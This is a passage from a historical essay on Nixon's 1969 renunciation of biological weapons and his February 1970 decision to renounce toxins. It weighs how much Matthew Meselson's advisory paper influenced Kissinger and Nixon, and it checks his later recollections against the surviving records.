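Nixon announced his decision at the White House on 25 November. A secret order of the same date, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), set out the details. The remaining research would cover areas such as immunisation and safety measures, and Laird would recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The order also allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where this was necessary to work out what defences the country needed. This exception had a sensible purpose, since nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without knowing what an attack might involve, but it left the government to judge which work was permitted. The order did not mention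 toxins.

The order treated chemical weapons very differently, keeping them for deterrence and retaliation. It extended the existing policy of no first use to incapacitating chemicals but exempted tear gas and herbicides, and it provided for a statement to the Senate that the Geneva Protocol did not cover either.

At half past six that evening Meselson telephoned Kissinger to say how pleased he was. A White House note of the call survives in the same file as Slater's letter. Meselson said he did not see how the president could have reached a better set of decisions, and asked whether his paper had been of any use. Kissinger said it had, because "it showed the outside and inside communities working together". He said the White House had worked quietly, which had made it hard for opponents to organise. He also complained that when the administration made a bureaucratically difficult move, liberals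 tended to blame it for not going further.

Kissinger's answer is limited evidence, since he was being courteous to a man asking for reassurance. Still, he could easily have said that the paper had persuaded him, and he gave a political reason instead. Support from a well-known scientist outside the government showed that the policy would have respectable allies. Kissinger had spoken earlier that day to Fulbright, who was also pleased and had mentioned Meselson's testimony. Early in December, when Kissinger sent Nixon a summary of the congratulations, he listed Meselson sixth and described him as "one of the most active young scientists" in public discussion of the subject. He did not mention a paper or any part in the review in that entry.

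### Pressure over chemical weapons

Most of the public anger of 1968 and 1969 was about chemicals. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after the Army tested nerve gas there. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American base on Okinawa and sickened more than twenty people. The leak revealed that the United States was storing such weapons on the island. Congress had learned of a plan to carry 27,000 tons of poison gas to the East Coast and dump it at sea. Critics at home and abroad condemned the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

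None of these scandals involved germs. They explain why Laird wanted a review and why the administration wanted something good to announce, but not why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones. He did so partly because each programme had become a liability to the other. During the summer, Laird told his staff that the department should stop using the term "CBW", which lumped the programmes together, and the first item in Nixon's secret order abolished the term. Once officials had separated the two, Nixon could offer a dramatic concession on biological weapons while protecting the chemical programme. He could also leave tear gas alone. Kissinger told Meselson that there could be no major decision on it until the war was over.

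Biological weapons were easier to give up because few people in the armed forces were counting on them and no important mission depended on them. The reason was not simply technical failure, since the military's scientists believed in the weapons. Jonathan Tucker, reviewing a history of the programme by Ed Regis in Issues in Science and Technology, observed that it "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" just when Nixon ended it.

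Diplomacy partly explains why the decision came when it did. Britain had already submitted a draft treaty in Geneva, and in the autumn the Soviet Union brought the United Nations its own proposal, which also covered chemical weapons. State Department records show that American diplomats were asking for instructions. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in serious difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled, and said he hoped for a decision to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Kissinger replied that the National Security Council would soon take up the question. The Office of the Historian also presents the announcement as a way to make Senate approval of the Protocol easier.

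Nixon saw an advantage for himself as well. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this because he lacked the confidence of the public and of foreign leaders. Nixon thought it would give the liberals on his staff "something to think about".

### How historians have explained it

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to Wampler, so historians have had to reconstruct their reasons from the official papers. Wampler names Meselson as a key critic whose studies showed Kissinger that the weapons were risky and of limited use. He adds that officials were already thinking along similar lines.

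Tucker and Mahan focus largely on the government's own process, with Laird, Kissinger and the science advisers as the main actors, and name Meselson only in an endnote. Their account usefully corrects the story of the airport ramp, but an account built on official files is likely to understate the role of people who worked through conversations, committees and other people's letters. The PSAC study, which is important in any official history, was partly Meselson's work.

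Other historians have focused more on what the government stood to lose. David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009) covers how the Army's leaders responded to the review, and so bears on why the programme had such weak defenders. Susan Wright, a historian of science who edited *Biological Warfare and Disarmament* (2002), has given more weight to the interests of the great powers, which could give up biological weapons with little loss while they kept nuclear ones. Her explanation has something in common with Meselson's argument about cheap weapons, which also appealed to American self-interest.

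These explanations conflict less than they appear to, because they account for different parts of the decision. Weak military demand and Laird's support for renunciation best explain why Nixon chose to renounce the weapons. By 18 November the Joint Chiefs stood alone, and they would probably have remained in the minority even if Meselson had said nothing. The scandals, Congress and the diplomatic calendar explain why the question came up in 1969, but not why Nixon included incapacitating germs and the existing stocks, when a promise of no first use would have satisfied the Geneva Protocol. On that point, the advice in the surviving papers that most closely matches his decision came from the committee whose panel included Meselson.

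## The toxin decision of February 1970 and the credit given to Meselson

Nixon's November order kept chemical weapons for retaliation and gave up biological ones, but it did not mention toxins, which did not fit neatly into either class. The omission was probably an oversight, because officials soon disagreed about what the president had meant. Before the end of the year, the New York Times reported that agencies were disputing how to classify toxins. The State Department lists a Pentagon talking paper about the story among its records of the period.

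If toxins were classed as biological weapons, the military would have to destroy its stocks and restrict itself to research on defence, whereas it could go on developing and storing them if they were classed as chemical weapons. Existing usage did not settle the question. Meselson (1970) noted in *What Policy for Toxins?* that American military texts had called toxins biological until recently, while a report by the UN secretary-general called them chemical.

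### The review and its three options

On 31 December 1969, Kissinger used *National Security Study Memorandum 85* (NSSM 85) to order a separate review of toxins. He told the interdepartmental group that had written the earlier report to examine how toxins were produced, what the United States could already do with them, how useful they were to the military and how they affected the country's international position. The group's report was due on 16 January.

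According to a note published with Kissinger's order, Guhin had already written on 18 December that the size of the toxin programme should depend on how useful toxins were "as chemical weapons" and whether stockpiling them helped national security. The White House staff were therefore looking beyond how toxins were defined a month before Meselson advised them to do so, although Guhin's wording leaned towards classing toxins as chemical.

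The review produced three options, which divided the government differently from the November decision.

| Option | What the United States could keep | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| I | All toxin weapons | The Joint Chiefs |
| II | Only toxin weapons made by chemical synthesis | Laird and DuBridge |
| III | No toxin weapons, only research for defence | The State Department, ACDA and the US Information Agency |

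None of these options allowed the United States to use toxins first, since Nixon had already ruled out the first use of lethal or incapacitating chemicals. Option II, apparently a compromise, would have given up nearly every toxin the country could then make, because production still meant growing bacteria or harvesting plants and animals. It would mainly have protected future weapons, since Meselson expected chemists to be able to synthesise a number of toxins within several years.

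DuBridge, who in October had endorsed giving up all offensive biological weapons, now took the middle position, Option II. According to the Office of the Historian, he thought the public would accept it more readily than Option I, and that it would restrict the Pentagon less. He also wanted the report to state that toxins were "chemical substances" and differed from other chemicals only in coming mainly from organisms.

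Gerard Smith, the director of ACDA, thought either alternative to Option III could do serious political damage because both would undermine the president's November announcement. According to the Office of the Historian, he also thought that giving up synthetic toxins would not harm American security. Smith added that it would not stop American negotiators from insisting on separate treaties for biological and chemical weapons, or from demanding verification of a chemical weapons treaty. This mattered because the administration wanted to ban biological weapons without also giving up nerve gas.

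### Meselson's paper

Meselson sent Kissinger his eight-page paper on 20 January and revised it two days later. He also sent it to several other people involved in the question. The Meselson Archive's *1970*, an index of his letters, shows that one of them was Ivan Bennett, who chaired the science advisers' panel on these weapons.

He began by saying that technical arguments could support classifying toxins as either chemical or biological weapons. Toxins resembled chemical weapons in that they did not multiply or cause epidemics, and they resembled biological weapons in how they were made and the illnesses they caused. In anthrax, cholera, diphtheria and tetanus, he wrote, bacterial toxins produce the main symptoms. He argued that the government should therefore base its policy on what it wanted to achieve, and he named three aims: meeting military needs, preventing the spread of weapons,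 and protecting the president's authority and credibility.

To assess military need, he compared toxins with the nerve agents the Army already had. Nerve agents act quickly and can kill through the skin, so enemy troops have to wear heavy protective suits. Some also contaminate the ground for days. Many toxins act slowly, do not penetrate the skin, and pose little hazard once they have settled, so a soldier would need only a mask.

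This difference mattered because the United States expected to use chemical weapons only in reply to a chemical attack, against an enemy already wearing protective gear. The weapons would kill few of these soldiers, but they would make the whole force slower and clumsier by keeping it in suits. Toxins, however poisonous, would barely hinder the soldiers and would kill many unprotected civilians.

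Meselson conceded that research could probably produce toxins deadlier than nerve gas under battlefield conditions, which would reduce the weight of munitions an army had to transport. But he thought this would save little, because a large chemical campaign in Europe would need tens of tons of nerve agent munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam were already using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day.

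Meselson's argument was weaker when applied to incapacitating toxins. The Army had no satisfactory incapacitating chemical, and he admitted that a toxin might fill the gap where no ordinary chemical could. He argued, however, that a country that would use incapacitating agents only in retaliation had no major need for one. This was reasonable under Nixon's policy, but it would not persuade an officer who thought a later president might change it.

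In the second part of the paper, he applied his old argument about cheap weapons to toxins. No country appeared to have toxin weapons ready for use, and the United States benefited from keeping it that way. A cheap weapon that covered large areas would help poorer countries more, because they could not afford the enormous quantities of conventional munitions that the United States could. A state without nuclear weapons might also prefer toxins to germs for threatening cities, since toxins carried less stigma and uncertainty. He therefore argued that the United States should avoid pioneering the technology.

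He added that a toxin programme would make the November renunciation harder to believe. The United States would have to keep secret laboratories at Fort Detrick and a plant at Pine Bluff that could mass-produce germs, and advocates of biological weapons abroad could point to both. Without toxins, Pine Bluff could end all military work, and defensive research could continue with little or no secrecy.

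This argument was much stronger against Option I than against Option II. A programme limited to chemical synthesis would not need vats for growing bacteria, so the government could still have closed the germ plant. Meselson did not discuss Option II separately, but his warning about pioneering new technology applied especially to it, because American scientists would have had to develop a practical method of synthesis.

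In the last part, Meselson wrote that the world had praised Nixon's decision, and that a toxin programme would squander this goodwill and create cynicism among people who would otherwise support him. He quoted a Washington Post editorial of 9 January on the president's intentions: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." The line is effective because few members of the public would see a moral difference between spreading typhoid, which is an infection, and spreading botulism, which is poisoning by a toxin. It worked equally well against Option II, since botulism would be just as bad for the victim whether the toxin was made by chemists or by bacteria.

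### From Kissinger's office to Key Biscayne

Kissinger thanked Meselson on 27 January and said he was passing the paper to the member of his staff most directly involved. His reply does not show that he had read it himself. On 9 February, however, Guhin attached the whole paper to a briefing for Kissinger, which survives in the same file as Slater's letter of the previous summer. Guhin's short outline of the paper's main points covered the military comparison at some length, included the Post's line about typhoid and botulism, and reproduced Meselson's conclusion about the spread of toxin weapons. It left out his argument about Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff.

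Guhin wrote the briefing because Kissinger was due to see Meselson at five o'clock on Wednesday 11 February. Guhin expected them to talk mainly about the Geneva Protocol, tear gas and herbicides. If Meselson brought up toxins, Guhin suggested asking him how he would make a lasting distinction between toxins and other chemicals. This was a good question because the paper had argued that definitions should not decide the policy, even though any ban would need a definition of toxins.

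The meeting probably did not take place. Smith's and DuBridge's memoranda are in a folder for a National Security Council meeting on toxins dated the same day, so Kissinger may have been busy with toxins. Meselson's letter to him five days later does not mention a recent conversation, nor does Meselson's account of the toxin decision in the Statecraft interview. On 5 March Kissinger apologised for being unable to see him "last week", but this must refer to a later appointment. Even if they met on 11 February, toxins were not the main item on their agenda.

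By Meselson's account, Kissinger's paper for the president recommended Option II. Meselson never asked why, but guessed that Kissinger needed Laird's help on other issues and did not want to fight him over this one. Kissinger reportedly changed his mind before the decision. Nixon wrote "OPTION III", and on 14 February the White House announced from his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida, that the United States was renouncing toxins too.

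Meselson wrote to Nixon the next day that later generations might see the decision as "a crucial choice in the life of our species". His paper had circulated privately until then. According to the Meselson CBW Archive, the Congressional Record reprinted it on 18 February, too late to affect the outcome.

### Meselson's account of the decision

Meselson told Statecraft a more dramatic story, in which Kissinger wanted the toxin paper one evening at Key Biscayne and could not find it. At about eight o'clock he tried to call Meselson, who was out to dinner, and then called Paul Doty, who could not find his copy either. At half past ten or eleven Kissinger called Doty again to say that the paper had turned up and that Nixon had decided to prohibit toxins however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon,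 and that nobody cared much about toxins anyway.

Meselson witnessed none of this and learned of it later from others. Parts of his account fit the evidence. The paper did have such a section, Kissinger had received a summary of it that week, and Nixon chose the option Meselson wanted over the advice of his defence secretary, his science adviser and the Joint Chiefs. More than fifty years later, Meselson also correctly remembered which option Laird, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department had supported.

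Statecraft's interviewer had a record of Nixon's movements at Key Biscayne, which showed that he talked with Kissinger for about eight minutes until 6:45, then watched a film with his wife and members of the Eisenhower family. The interviewer suggested that Nixon returned to the paper after the film, at about 10:30. The timing is compatible with Meselson's story, but the record cannot show what Nixon and Kissinger discussed or which argument persuaded Nixon.

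Meselson's memory of the editorial is less accurate. He told Statecraft that it contained the question, "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" But Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, and Meselson's own paper relied on that fact when it compared toxins with the nerve agents in the American arsenal.

Other parts of the interview have similar problems. Meselson said the British wanted to keep toxins and so preferred to call them chemical weapons. But in January 1970 he had written that the British draft treaty already banned growing bacteria to make toxin weapons, and that the British government was willing to consider extending it to cover toxins explicitly. He attributed the missile defence plan behind his own 1969 Senate testimony to Ronald Reagan, but Reagan was then governor of California. He also said he had never written anything warning that biological weapons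 were terrible, although he had helped organise a public petition about them.

The Key Biscayne story could still be true despite these mistakes. People often remember being told something important but get the surrounding details wrong, and Kissinger may well have said what Meselson reports. But Kissinger tended to flatter people, and he had reason to tell a useful outside adviser that his paper had persuaded the president. A note of the calls to Doty, or a comment by Nixon on the paper, would make the story much stronger.

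Others besides Meselson made the argument about credibility. The Post had published it before he wrote, and he reported that many senior scientists agreed with it. Smith gave the same reason for supporting Option III. By Meselson's own account, the State Department thought the country would look bad if it seemed to want to kill people with toxins. Geoffrey Edsall, a Massachusetts public health official, wrote to Meselson on 10 February about letters to Nixon and Laird on bacterial toxins, according to the Meselson Archive.

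Some of these people may have taken the point from Meselson. The same index lists a letter of 15 January following up a meeting at ACDA, and he was sending his paper to other people that month, so Smith's advice may not have been independent of Meselson's. But if Nixon cared mainly about protecting his November announcement, he could have reached Option III from Smith's advice or the Post. In his paper, Meselson put that argument in a form convenient for a president and gave a detailed assurance that the military would lose little by accepting it.

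### Credit and lessons since

Kissinger soon began to praise Meselson in general terms. In September 1970 the University of Chicago's alumni association asked Kissinger to assess Meselson, whom it was considering for an award. Kissinger's staff first checked whether a favourable reply was wise. Robert Behr, Guhin's superior, described Meselson as liberal and opposed to chemical and biological weapons, but "candid and helpful to us". In his letter, Kissinger praised Meselson's "very active and effective role" in informing the public and advising government agencies, but did not mention the toxin paper. He also wrote that the two men had had more contact since he moved to Washington than at Harvard, which makes their earlier friendship look less important than Meselson later suggested.

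In a private telephone call in January 1971, Kissinger told McGeorge Bundy that he always used Meselson as an example of "how concerned scientists can solve a problem". This private praise is better evidence of Kissinger's respect than a letter of recommendation, but the remark does not identify which problem Meselson had solved, or how.

Later accounts have been less careful. The Nixon Foundation wrote in 2012 that Nixon had announced an end to all research, when in fact defensive work continued. Statecraft's claim that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man" goes further than its own interview, in which Meselson says that the State Department supported the same option and that "you can't really be sure why things happen in the world".

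Statecraft presented the case as a lesson in how to persuade a president with a single memorandum. The interviewer asked what chemical and biological deterrence could teach people worried about AI and other modern threats. Meselson did not discuss AI and rejected the premise, saying that he had never had anything to do with deterrence and had argued only that countries should not have the weapons. That fairly summarizes his aim but not his reasoning, because in 1969 he had argued that the United States could safely give up lethal germs since its nuclear weapons already deterred attack. Anyone applying his example to another weapon would need to ask whether the country giving it up has a comparable substitute.

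Meselson's advice to people working against the spread of other weapons was "Go to the top", but he immediately doubted that many could follow it. He was not sure he could have done it himself without Kissinger, though he thought he might have persuaded Bundy, and he said that even a very distinguished person would not find it easy on most issues. The interviewer suggested that another lesson was to have arguments and papers ready when the chance came, as Meselson had. The history of the toxin paper supports this lesson better than it supports going to the top. The paper reached Kissinger while the government was still choosing between three options, and Guhin, who already knew Meselson's work, turned it into a page that a busy man could use.

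Meselson later had access to Kissinger on tear gas, but achieved little without such an opening. On 15 December 1970 he did see Kissinger, and asked him to extend the policy of no first use to tear gas and herbicides. He brought photographs of dead vegetation and reported that commanders in Vietnam thought both weapons only slightly useful. Kissinger took him seriously enough to request a formal review. Meselson and Doty were still sending proposals in May 1972, and in July Kissinger thanked them for a "thought-provoking" letter. The Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol until December 1974, after Nixon had resigned. Meselson had Kissinger's attention and made much the same argument as before, but American troops were using tear gas in the field, and Kissinger still wanted to wait until the war was over.
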